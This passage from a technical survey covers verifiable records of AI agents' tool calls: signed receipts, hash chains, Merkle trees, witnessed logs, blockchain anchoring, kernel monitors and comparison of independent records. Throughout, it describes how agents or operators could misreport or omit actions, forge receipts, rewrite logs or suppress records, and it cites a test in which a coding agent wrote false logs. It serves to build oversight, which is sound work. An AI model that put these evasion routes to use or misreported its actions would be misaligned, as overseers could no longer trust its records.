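| A claim that nothing was found, when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
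| A web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and about 12 milliseconds of added delay. The 91% matches the average of the results by language. But the rates by error type in the table average 87%, when they should also average 91% because each type had the same number of scenarios. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are well above the 68% detection rate of the best alternative tested, a trained classifier that raised false alarms on 10% of the clean scenarios.

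Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones. They are probably also rarer. Two-thirds of the test scenarios contained an error. If only 1% of an agent's real answers contained one, the system would raise about four false alarms for every error it caught.

In the printed receipt format, the HMAC covers the identifier, the tool's name, both hashes and the time, but not the number of results or the key facts. Someone able to edit stored receipts could change "3 emails" to "5 emails" and the HMAC would still be valid, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate it.

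These receipts are evidence against a model that misreports its work, but they don't protect against a dishonest operator. The operator controls the runtime and its key, so it can install another package and issue a valid receipt for lodash. An outside overseer would also need that key to check the HMAC. With a digital signature, the overseer wouldn't need the secret key, but the operator could still sign false receipts.

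An attacker who takes over the client may be able to forge receipts too. Agent Receipts, an open specification, warns that if the signing key is inside the agent's process, anyone who can run code there can forge them. It recommends keeping the key in a separate background program, which makes theft harder but still leaves the operator in control of the key.

A runtime's receipts don't expose a malicious router either, because the runtime would execute an altered call and issue an accurate receipt for it.

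### Receipts from a proxy or gateway

A proxy between the client and the MCP server can sign receipts without relying on the client's honesty. Two proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) take this approach.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format in which a proxy checks each call against the operator's rules and signs its decision to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for a person's approval. Anyone with the proxy's public key can check the receipt offline. The receipt can also include a hash of the rules in force. The draft specifies exactly how to compute this hash, so an auditor who has the published rules can confirm that the hash matches them.

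A receipt recording that a call was allowed doesn't show that the tool ran. Farley warns that people often confuse permission with execution, and recommends a second receipt after execution when the outcome matters. The format also forbids raw arguments and makes the hash of the input optional. A receipt with only the required fields would show that the proxy allowed the command tool to run, but not whether the command named lodash or a malicious package. An overseer who relies on such receipts should require the input hash.

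The draft also requires anyone checking a receipt to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt itself, because a forger could sign a receipt with their own key and include that key in it. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier version exposed the weakness. A receipt may also list evidence for the decision, such as another company's confirmation of where some data came from. This evidence counts as independent only if that company signed the claim with its own key and is not controlled by whoever signed the receipt.

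The current version dates from August 2026 and expires on 2 March 2027. It is an independent submission, not the product of an IETF working group. It corrects contradictory instructions about which bytes to sign. A reviewer found the contradiction by building his own program to check receipts. Two programs that followed the earlier text could have disagreed about whether the same receipt was valid.

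*Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) builds on this format for audits. It makes some optional fields mandatory and requires an outside timestamp. Another field lets two agents show that they exchanged identical bytes even if the intermediary was compromised.

The second proposal, *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), places a gateway in a separate process from the agent. The agent must present a signed permission that lists the tools it may use. The gateway checks the permission, signs a receipt containing its decision and a hash of the input, stores the receipt, and only then forwards the call. A later crash therefore can't erase the decision, but the receipt can't contain the call's result. If the gateway can't reach the registry of keys and uses stored copies, it must mark the receipt "degraded" so that an overseer can give it less weight.

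This gateway would stop a hijacked agent from using a payment tool without permission. But it checks the tool's name, not its arguments. If a router replaced lodash with another package, the gateway would allow the install, because the same command tool installs both. The receipt would contain the hash of the altered command. A gateway that covers only MCP also makes no receipt when the client uses a built-in command tool.

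AgentROA's prospects are poor. The draft was last revised in April 2026, and the IETF's document tracker has listed it as expired and archived since October. Developers can still use the design.

In both proposals, the company that operates the agent would normally run the proxy and hold its key. An overseer could use the receipts to catch a compromised client that logged a different command, but not to catch the operator. If an independent company ran the proxy instead, the receipts would be evidence against the operator, but that company could read the agent's tool traffic, as a router can.

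### Signatures from client and server

Signet, an open-source project from Prismer-AI, lets both the client and the server sign records of a tool call. The client signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the arguments, the intended server, the time and a nonce. The server can check this signature before it acts, and refuse calls that are too old or have been replayed. It can then sign a second record that covers the client's receipt, the response and the outcome.

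The client's signature alone shows that someone with a particular key intended to make a particular call at a particular time. As Prismer-AI states, it doesn't show that the server executed the call or that the named owner really controls the key. If the server signs too, neither side can plausibly give a different account of the call later. For example, a client that requested a malicious package couldn't claim to have requested lodash, and the server couldn't claim to have received a different command.

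This works only if different parties hold the two keys. Signet has a proxy mode for servers whose developers haven't added support for it. The proxy signs for the client and then adds the second signature itself, by default with a temporary key. Both signatures come from one program under one operator's control, and the server has confirmed nothing. An overseer who finds two valid signatures on a receipt still has to check who held each key.

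The agent's software can also limit what a receipt covers. OpenAI's kit for building agents doesn't supply a tool call's arguments when Signet needs them, so Signet signs only the tool's name. A receipt for installing the lodash package would then look the same as one for installing malware.

### Sello's receipts from the receiving service

In Figuera's *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the call holds the signing key. The service sees the request directly, and if a separate company runs it, that company has less reason than the agent's operator to misrepresent what happened. Figuera compares this to a notary and to Apple's system for finding lost items, in which strangers' phones report a tag's location in a form that only the tag's owner can read.

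His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. **The agent presents a token.** The token authorises the agent to use the service. It also contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
2. **The service verifies the token.** It checks the issuer's signature and extracts the owner's key.
3. **The service acts.** It carries out the request or refuses it.
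4. **The service writes and encrypts a record.** The record contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status and the time. Only the owner can decrypt it.
5. **The service signs the encrypted record.** It uses its own private key, which neither the agent nor the operator has.
6. **The service publishes the receipt.** It sends the receipt to a transparency log, which returns proof that the receipt is included.
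7. **The owner finds and checks the receipt.** The owner searches the log for a hash of the token. For each result, the owner verifies the log's proof, looks up the service's public key, checks the signature and decrypts the record.

The owner doesn't need the agent's help in the last step, so a compromised agent can't alter the record. But the owner must trust whoever issues the token. If the operator could obtain a token containing its own encryption key, the service would encrypt the receipts to the operator.

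Receipts take little storage or processing time. In Figuera's tests on an Apple laptop, a receipt took up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request or response. The service needed a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create one, and the owner needed 0.28 milliseconds to verify it. At these rates, a service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use a little under half of one processor core for receipts, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about half a minute. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the times don't include sending receipts over a network, which a service could do in the background after answering the agent.

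Sello would not fit the build repair very well. The MCP server runs on the developer's machine, so an attacker who controlled that machine could probably steal the server's key. The package registry would be a better choice to sign the receipts, but it would need to receive the agent's token with each download, and public packages normally require no login. Sello is better suited to email, payments and private code hosts, where each request already belongs to an account.

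The designs also differ in whether a receipt can include the result and where it ends up.

| Design | Who holds the signing key | Is the result covered? | Where the receipt goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NabaOS | The agent's runtime | Yes | Local storage |
| Farley's format | Usually the operator's proxy | Only in a second receipt | Wherever the operator keeps it; a public log is optional |
| AgentROA | Usually the operator's gateway | No | The gateway's own store; a public log is optional |
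| Signet | The client, and optionally the server | If the server signs | Local log |
| Sello | The service that receives the call | Yes | Public log |

### Objections to service-signed receipts

When Figuera published the design, no service issued Sello receipts, and he concedes that none had a reason to. Signing gives a service extra work and creates permanent evidence that someone could use against it. He suggests this could change if regulators required receipts, customers paid more for services that provide them, or payment systems refused to pay a service until it had issued one.

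Regulation may give services less reason to issue receipts than Figuera hopes. He points to the EU's AI Act, which has rules on automatic logging for high-risk systems and on keeping those logs for six months. A company could meet a general duty to keep logs with records it writes itself, so services would need to issue receipts only if a regulator specifically demanded independent records. Making payment depend on a receipt would be a more direct incentive, because a service that didn't sign would lose money immediately.

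A service may also sign a false record, either to help the operator or to hide its own misconduct. The publisher of postmark-mcp, for example, could have issued accurate receipts for every email but left out the copies sent to the attacker. Figuera proposes checking for receipts from several services. If an action involved a code host, a payment company and an email service, there should be receipts from all three, and a lone receipt would look suspicious. This helps only when an action involves several independent services, and he describes it as an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee.

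A dishonest service could also sign an old event again as if it had happened twice. The owner's software treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signer, token, action, input, output and time to the nearest second. This catches simple copies but not copies with a new time.

Stolen signing keys are a problem for every kind of receipt. Under Flores's proposal for provider signatures, auditors must reject even old signatures after a key is stolen. Sello avoids some of this loss by using the time the public log received each receipt. A thief can write any date inside a receipt but can't backdate its entry in the public log, so receipts logged before the theft remain usable. Forgeries logged before the service revokes the key will still pass, so the damage depends on how quickly the service notices the theft.

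Looking up public keys is another weak point. Sello's first version relies on a signed file that matches each key to a service. Whoever controls that file could list their own key under a bank's name and issue receipts that appear to come from the bank. Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects a later version to use an established identity system.

If the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read the past receipts. A thief who copies the key can read every receipt published for that owner, because the encrypted records stay in the public log.

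A stranger without a key can still learn something from the log, because a receipt's contents are encrypted but its label isn't. The label names the signing service and includes the hash of the agent's token. An observer could count the calls made with one token, see when each was logged and list the services involved. This might reveal that a company's agents had started using a particular bank or supplier. Anyone who has the token can also compute its hash and find all its receipts.

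Figuera requires tokens too random to guess and suggests private information retrieval, which lets the owner search a log without revealing what they are looking for. However, the labels would still be public. Issuing a new token for each session would help more, since an observer couldn't easily link one session to the next.

### Signed permission to act and to pay

A receipt may show that an agent made a payment but not that anyone authorised it. Otsuka and colleagues identify this gap in MCP, where a tool call contains no verifiable link to the user's consent or to the rules that allowed it. In a dispute, an overseer would need to compare a signed permission with a signed record of the action.

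In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long. The statement also includes a hash of the operator's instructions and identifies the state of the model. It goes into an append-only log before the agent takes control. Only the user's key can create a valid permission, so the operator can't widen one afterwards and claim that the user agreed. The signature doesn't show what the agent then did.

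In payments, a signed permission of this kind is called a *mandate*. Suppose a user signs a mandate to spend up to $100 on cloud computing, and the seller signs a receipt for $99.50. An overseer can check that the purchase was within the limit without trusting the agent or its operator. If the receipt showed $150, the overseer would know that the agent had exceeded its permission or the seller had overcharged.

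Farley's format includes a related receipt for spending, which records the amount, the currency, the decision and roughly how much of the budget has been used. It leaves out the company, the agent and the size of the budget so that a seller can confirm that a purchase is authorised without learning how much more the buyer could pay. An auditor would need other records to identify whose agent spent the money.

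Payment companies have better reasons than most to adopt signed records, because they already have to settle disputes over who authorised a charge. Figuera names three payment systems for agents that were emerging in 2026: one from Stripe, one from Skyfire, and one from Cloudflare and Stripe together. He suggests that such systems could link receipts to payments, but doesn't claim that they already require it.

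The available figures for receipts in general suggest that developers are beginning to use them. Farley lists 11 pieces of software connected with his format and puts their combined downloads at more than 10,000 a month. Seven of them, all from his own organisation, ScopeBlind, create receipts. The other four check, read or store receipts, or evaluate the rules behind them. Signet works with at least ten agent frameworks, and developers can install it in Claude Code from Anthropic's official plugin marketplace. Neither project's figures show how many working agents produce receipts, or whether anyone outside the operator's company checks them.

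Competing formats make receipts harder for outsiders to check. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another draft from August, describes substantial parallel work and does not claim that signing records, linking them together or verifying them offline is new. An overseer whose agents use several services could need different software and a different way to find trusted keys for each format.

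## Logs that reveal alteration

A signature on a receipt or log entry reveals changes by outsiders, but whoever holds the signing key can replace the record and sign the new one. Anyone who can write to the log can also delete a record. An overseer may read the log of the build repair months later, which gives the operator plenty of time to do either.

### Hash chains

A *hash chain* links the entries so that a change to one affects all those after it. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, much as in Guan's scheme for streamed responses. Three entries from the build repair would look like this:

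| Entry | Content | Link to the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: `npm install lodash` | A fixed starting value |
| 2 | Output of npm: lodash installed | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | Tool call: run the build | Hash of entry 2 |

If someone changes the package name in entry 1, that entry's hash no longer matches the value stored in entry 2. If the forger corrects that value, the hash of entry 2 changes too and no longer matches the value stored in entry 3. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

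A forger who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which leaves a valid chain with a false history. To expose this, someone outside the forger's control must hold a copy of the latest hash, called the *head*. The head depends on every entry up to that point, so checking the log against this 32-byte value reveals a change to any of them. Without the copy, a forger could edit or remove the last entry without breaking a link, because no later entry contains its hash.

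*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and records every decision in such a chain. Operators can copy the chain's head to storage that doesn't allow changes. The paper acknowledges that without that copy, nobody could detect that a privileged user had rewritten the entire log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about signed logs. Even if every signature and link is valid, an auditor can't rule out that the operator rewrote the chain unless an independent party holds an earlier head.

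Operators sometimes have to delete personal data from a log that must otherwise stay unchanged. aiAuthZ allows this because its chain covers hashes of the sensitive content rather than the content itself. The operator can erase the sensitive content of an old entry and the chain still verifies. An auditor can then confirm what the system decided but can no longer read the erased details.

### Forward integrity

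A machine that writes a log often holds the key that protects it, so an intruder who steals the key could forge old entries as well as new ones. In 1997, Bellare and Yee defined *forward integrity*, the property that a break-in doesn't let the intruder change earlier entries undetected. The machine achieves this by replacing its key regularly and erasing the old one. If it does so after every entry, it protects entry *i* with an authentication code made with key *K*ᵢ, then calculates

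*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ)

and erases *K*ᵢ. An intruder who finds the current key can calculate all later keys but can't reverse the hash function to recover earlier ones. An auditor who has kept the first key in a safe place can calculate every key and check every entry.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a computationally light method that also stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. On a gateway like the one Microsoft investigated, entries from before the takeover would still be good evidence. But the intruder can keep adding valid entries with the current key, so an overseer still needs to know when the takeover began.

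Forward integrity doesn't protect against an operator who was dishonest from the start, because they could keep a copy of the first key and later forge any entry. An outside copy of the head protects against both intruders and operators, but only for entries made before someone took the copy.

### Merkle trees

To show that an old entry belongs to a hash chain with a known head, the operator must supply a link for every later entry. For a log with 100,000 entries, this could mean 100,000 hashes. A *Merkle tree* needs far fewer. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the *root*, remains. The root commits to every entry.

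Suppose a log has eight entries and the lodash installation is the third. Its *inclusion proof* consists of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these hashes in turn. If the final value equals the root, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor needs no other entry, so the rest of the log can remain private.

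An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. That is 3 hashes for eight entries and 17 for 100,000. At 32 bytes each, 17 hashes take up about half a kilobyte.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log contains the older version unchanged. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If the old root combined with this hash gives the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes can need more hashes. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the maximum as log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, where *n* is the number of entries in the newer log. For 100,000 entries, the maximum is 18 hashes.

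### Certificate Transparency

Laurie and colleagues describe the best-known use of these proofs. A web browser trusts hundreds of organisations to issue the certificates that identify websites, and any of them could issue a false one by mistake or on purpose. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where website owners can watch for ones they never requested. This makes it hard to use a false certificate secretly, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued. AEGIS's operators publish the measurements of their router code in a log for the same reason.

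When someone submits a certificate to a Certificate Transparency log, the log returns a signed promise to include it. If the operator breaks the promise, the signed promise is evidence of the failure. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. In six of them, a log had not included a certificate it had promised to add. An overseer of agents should therefore ask for an inclusion proof rather than accept a promise.

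Ayer traces only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. Most came from the design of the logging software, and two from cosmic rays. If a particle flips one bit of a hash before it enters the tree, the published root will never match the real entries, and the operator can't repair the log. A failed check on an action log is likewise a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove tampering.

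### Witnesses

A dishonest log operator can show one reader a version of the log that includes a malicious package and show another reader a version that omits it. Each version passes every check by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent this, so users have to trust the log's operator.

*Witnesses* remove much of the need for that trust. A witness is an outside service that stores the latest root it has received from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof, and the witness signs the root only if the proof is valid. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Figuera, whose Sello receipts go into a log of this kind, traces the idea to CoSi, a 2016 protocol.

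Witnessing takes little storage or computation because a witness stores only one root for each log and never reads the entries. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add a witnessed log to an ordinary web service. Each new root needs signatures from two of three witnesses, and collecting them adds less than a second.

If readers accept signatures from any 3 of 10 witnesses, an operator could show one history to three witnesses and another to three others, and all six would sign honestly. Valsorda notes that anyone monitoring such a log needs signatures from at least 8 of the 10, because any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three.

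If two of three witnesses must sign, any two signing groups also overlap, but they may share only one witness, which could sign both histories if it is dishonest. In Valsorda's example, his organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but an overseer who distrusts a log's operator should not count a witness run by that operator.

Public witnesses exist, but the number of devices can overstate how many are independent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices held by different custodians. All 15 belong to a network operated by TrustFabric, a team at Google, and the article calls for more independent organisations.

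Someone must also read the log, because witnesses check only that earlier entries are unchanged and would sign the root of a log full of malicious commands. The log's operator could hide recent entries from readers by giving them an old root with valid signatures. Valsorda's first version allowed this, but readers can detect an old root by checking the time on the witnesses' signatures.

### Agent Flight Recorder

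*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines hash chains and Merkle trees in a log designed for AI agents. It publishes the trees' roots on a *blockchain*, a public ledger maintained by many computers so that no single one can rewrite it.

For each action, the recorder stores:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the rules that evaluated it
- any human approval
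- the command that ran
- the result
- the documents and environment the agent used
- the versions of its code
- any other agent that delegated the task

The log leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It records the proposed call and the command that ran in separate fields, so if a client received a call to install lodash and ran something else, an honest recorder would reveal the difference. But the recorder works on the client's side, so if a router had replaced lodash before the call reached the client, both fields would contain the replacement.

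The recorder adds every event to a hash chain and groups the events into batches, typically of 100. Each batch *t* has a Merkle root *M*ₜ, which the recorder combines with the value from the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).

It then *anchors* the batch by publishing *R*ₜ on the blockchain with a reference to the previous value. A missing batch would break this second chain. The content of the events stays off the blockchain, encrypted with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three and read nothing else. But if a court forced the operator to hand over a batch's key, the recipient could read the whole batch.

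To test the system, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events in four ways, each at ten positions, including the last two. They added the protections one at a time.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
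| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final event, which no later event protects. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the finished batch already contained the final event's hash.

These percentages mainly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts. They depend on which hashes a forger can replace, and ten positions are not a statistical sample. A forger who altered an event and then recomputed all the stored hashes would pass the checks in the first two columns, which use no outside copy, and would be caught only by the anchored values.

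Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, which is negligible next to almost any tool call. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. The slowest 1% of recordings took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch.

The cost of anchoring depends on batch size and the choice of blockchain. Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for an intruder to rewrite events before their root is public. The figures below are for 100,000 events, at one event per second.

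| Events per batch | Time before anchoring | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and converted it to dollars at assumed prices, so real costs will vary. An operator could deliberately delay anchoring to gain time to alter the log, and no one would notice unless someone was checking that anchors arrive on schedule.

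### Blockchain anchors and witnessed logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain lets two companies settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. If the companies used a transparency log or a *timestamping authority* (a service that signs a hash together with the current time), they would have to agree on which log or authority to trust.

This advantage is smaller than it sounds. The companies must still know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and the operator has to publish this separately. If it waited until a dispute to identify its account, it could prepare several records and choose the most convenient. The paper's comparison also assumes that users of a transparency log must trust its operator, but they need to do so much less when the log has independent witnesses. The researchers did not test their system against any of the alternatives.

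| | Witnessed log | Blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|
| What exposes a second history | Witnesses refuse to sign a root that conflicts with an earlier one | The conflicting root doesn't match the one on the blockchain |
| Whom an overseer must trust | Enough of the witnesses | The computers that maintain the blockchain |
| What the parties must settle beforehand | The log and its witnesses | The operator's account and the blockchain |
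| Outside cost | Some public witnesses are free | About $2.30 per 100,000 events in the example above |

A witnessed log looks like the simpler choice for most overseers. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that storage that prevents overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two companies have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain makes more sense if the parties to a future dispute don't yet know each other. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that an append-only log run by the operator can reveal tampering but still leaves the overseer dependent on the operator.

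Neither method preserves the log itself. The public has only a hash, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, an overseer can prove that a log existed but can't read it. An overseer should therefore regularly receive copies of the entries along with the roots.

### Unchanged entries can still be false

All these methods show that an entry has not changed since someone recorded its hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs aider left out the model's reply, and in the other half it added a sentence that the model had never produced, but the hash chain verified in all 28.

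A witness or a blockchain would not have helped, because the records were false before anyone hashed them. Neither would expose a command that a router altered before an honest client logged it. Omitted entries are a separate problem, because an inclusion proof can only confirm an entry that exists.

Few agents have even this limited protection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but in all three the agent's own software wrote it.

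Early anchoring makes lying harder because it limits when an operator can falsify an entry. If a log's root reaches independent witnesses within a minute, the operator has only that minute to do it, and may not yet know which actions someone will later question or what the package registry and the provider have recorded about them.

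## Missing entries and comparison between independent records

Hash chains, witnesses and blockchains protect the entries a log already has, but can't show that the log has an entry for every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, which protects the events it records but can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

An action can be missing from an auditor's view in three ways:

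- **Unrecorded action.** No recorder was in the action's path, as when a client's built-in command tool bypasses an MCP gateway.
- **Unsubmitted entry.** A recorder handled the action but never sent an entry to the log, because of dishonesty, a crash or the way its developers designed it.
- **Withheld entry.** The log contains the entry, but the auditor doesn't receive it.

Entries can go missing without any attack. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research coding agent that accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, 19 of 28 records from runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. Those records contained nothing false and looked complete.

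A log can also record an action in too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes coverage, whether an action appears in the log, from fidelity, whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that records a call to the command tool but omits the arguments has coverage but little fidelity.

Checking a record for expected entries finds only some gaps. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted every tool call from 48 records, then checked each record for the tools its task required. The check flagged 24 records and missed the other 24 because their tools were optional. Comparing each record with a second one flagged all 48, but both records came from the same process, so the test did not measure how well an independent recorder would do.

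### One valid receipt and the full set

Figuera distinguishes verifying a single receipt from having all of them. Suppose a public log holds 20 receipts from an agent's session and returns ten to the agent's owner. All ten pass every check, and the owner can't tell that ten more exist. The log's operator may have withheld them, the search index may not cover them, or the owner may have searched the wrong log. For example, the index of Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, may not support searches by the token label that Sello relies on.

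Figuera suggests three remedies for withheld entries:

- **Signed exhaustive results.** The log signs a statement that it has returned every matching entry up to a given log size. This is the cheapest remedy for the owner, but a dishonest operator can sign a false statement. The signature becomes useful as evidence if a missing receipt later turns up somewhere else.
- **Scanning the whole log.** The owner downloads every entry and searches them locally, so the operator can't filter the results. At 467 bytes per receipt, a log of 100 million receipts would be about 47 gigabytes, which a professional auditor could manage but few individual users would. The owner also needs a recent root signed by witnesses, to be sure that the download isn't an old, shorter version.
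- **Several independent logs.** Each service sends its receipts to several logs, and the owner searches them all. To hide a receipt, every log that received it would have to cooperate. But if all the logs run the same software, they may share the same indexing fault.

Scanning gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but Sello's first version provides none of them. Nor can any of the three recover a receipt that no service issued. If an agent acts only through services that issue no receipts, the owner finds an empty log, just as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack.

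He tentatively proposes that certain services issue "heartbeat" receipts at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent calls them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. He has not built this, and the operator might block the heartbeats too. Even if every heartbeat arrived, there would be no information about services outside the chosen group.

### Recording below the agent

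An overseer can find actions for which no service issues a receipt by recording what happens on the agent's machine. A program can start another program, open a file or connect to a network only by sending a request to the kernel, the central part of the operating system. A monitor in the kernel can observe these requests even if the agent never logs them.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor, built with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The monitor records the processes the agent starts, the files they open and their network connections. It also reads the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where they are in plain text. It uses three clues to link a response to the actions that follow: which process started which, whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response,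 and whether a file name, address or command from the response reappears in the action.

In the build repair, AgentSight could record both the response naming lodash and the npm process that followed. If a compromised client received the correct command, ran a different one and logged the correct one, AgentSight's record would contradict the log. But AgentSight reads the response after the router has forwarded it, so it can't detect whether the router changed it.

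Monitoring slowed Claude Code by 0.4 to 4.9% on three development tasks, with an average of 2.9%. These figures come from only three runs of each task with the monitor and three without.

AgentSight follows only the agent's own processes and the programs they start, but an agent can also leave behind a file or a scheduled task that an unrelated program uses hours later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each exchange with the model. The kernel monitor attaches the label to files and connections that the agent touches, then passes it on to any process that uses them later. In two case studies, AgentLoupe traced a delayed action and an action in a later session back to the exchanges that caused them. It slowed three tasks by 4.5 to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it attaches a label wrongly or misses a link, so an auditor should treat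 the links it finds as leads to check.

A recorder can also sit between the agent and its tools. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes wrappers around command-line programs, which record each call in a folder the agent can't write to. A separate program then compares these calls with the agent's account and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. In one example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its call had named Ashburn.

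In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's system, PunkGo, records each action in a Merkle tree in 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds and can handle about 400 actions a second, far more than one person's agents are likely to need. Zhang calls PunkGo a "sovereignty kernel", but it runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel. The agent performs an action and then submits a description of it, including hashes of the command and its output. PunkGo checks the description's format but not whether it is true.

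Zhang's completeness guarantee therefore covers only submitted actions that are within the agent's permissions and resource budget. In one test, PunkGo recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden attempts. An auditor looking for a misbehaving agent would want those attempts in the log. Zhang says recording them could be an optional addition, and suggests kernel monitoring as a future check on what agents submit.

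A company can also require every outgoing connection to pass through one gateway, which can record connections from a machine whose own monitor has failed. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway can record little more than its destination, time and volume unless it decrypts the messages. A gateway that decrypts messages can read and change them, as any router can. The gateway also can't record actions that stay on the machine, such as deleting a file.

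The value of all these records depends on who controls the recorder. Installing a kernel monitor normally requires administrator rights, so an agent without those rights can't easily switch it off. The machine's administrator can switch it off or edit its output. An overseer who distrusts the operator therefore needs to control the machine, or at least the monitor, and should have the monitor send its records off the machine immediately.

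### Comparing records with different writers

Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. They kept a ledger outside the agent's software that recorded everything that passed between the agent and the model, along with the processes that ran. They then compared the ledger with the agent's own record, treating items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the agent's record as fabrications.

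In a test where all the rules were fixed before the records existed, the comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean ones, though a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. On another set of records, in five formats, it detected 109 of 115 alterations. Careful reading did much worse. In a test with 115 altered records and their 115 originals, the best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

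Zhao explains why the second writer matters. Suppose an operator claims that its agent installed only approved packages, and the only record is the agent's log. If the agent also installed a forbidden package and didn't log it, the log would be the same as if the claim were true. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries would also be identical.

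A claim is easier to contradict than to support, because one proven exception is enough to contradict it, while support requires evidence about every action it covers. Zhao therefore recommends that the parties agree on the exact claim, the period, the records, who writes them and the decision rule before anyone examines the evidence.

### The build repair as an audit

Suppose the claim is that the agent installed only packages that the model had named in a tool call during the repair session. The project uses a private package registry that signs a receipt for each download, and a monitor like AgentSight runs on the developer's machine. The table lists the packages in each record when nothing is wrong and in two cases where the records disagree.

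| Record | All is well | Changed package | Extra download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's record of the response | lodash | lodash | lodash |
| Client's log | lodash | another package | lodash |
| System-level record of commands | lodash | another package | lodash |
| Registry's receipts | lodash | another package | lodash and a second package |

The auditor first has to establish that the entries belong to the same session. Timestamps alone are unreliable, and a reseller may have sent the request through an account shared with other customers. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes passing a shared identifier from the user through the agent to each service, so that it appears in all their records. A registry's receipts may contain only hashes, in which case the auditor could confirm that a hash matches lodash but might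 need the registry's own files to identify an unfamiliar package.

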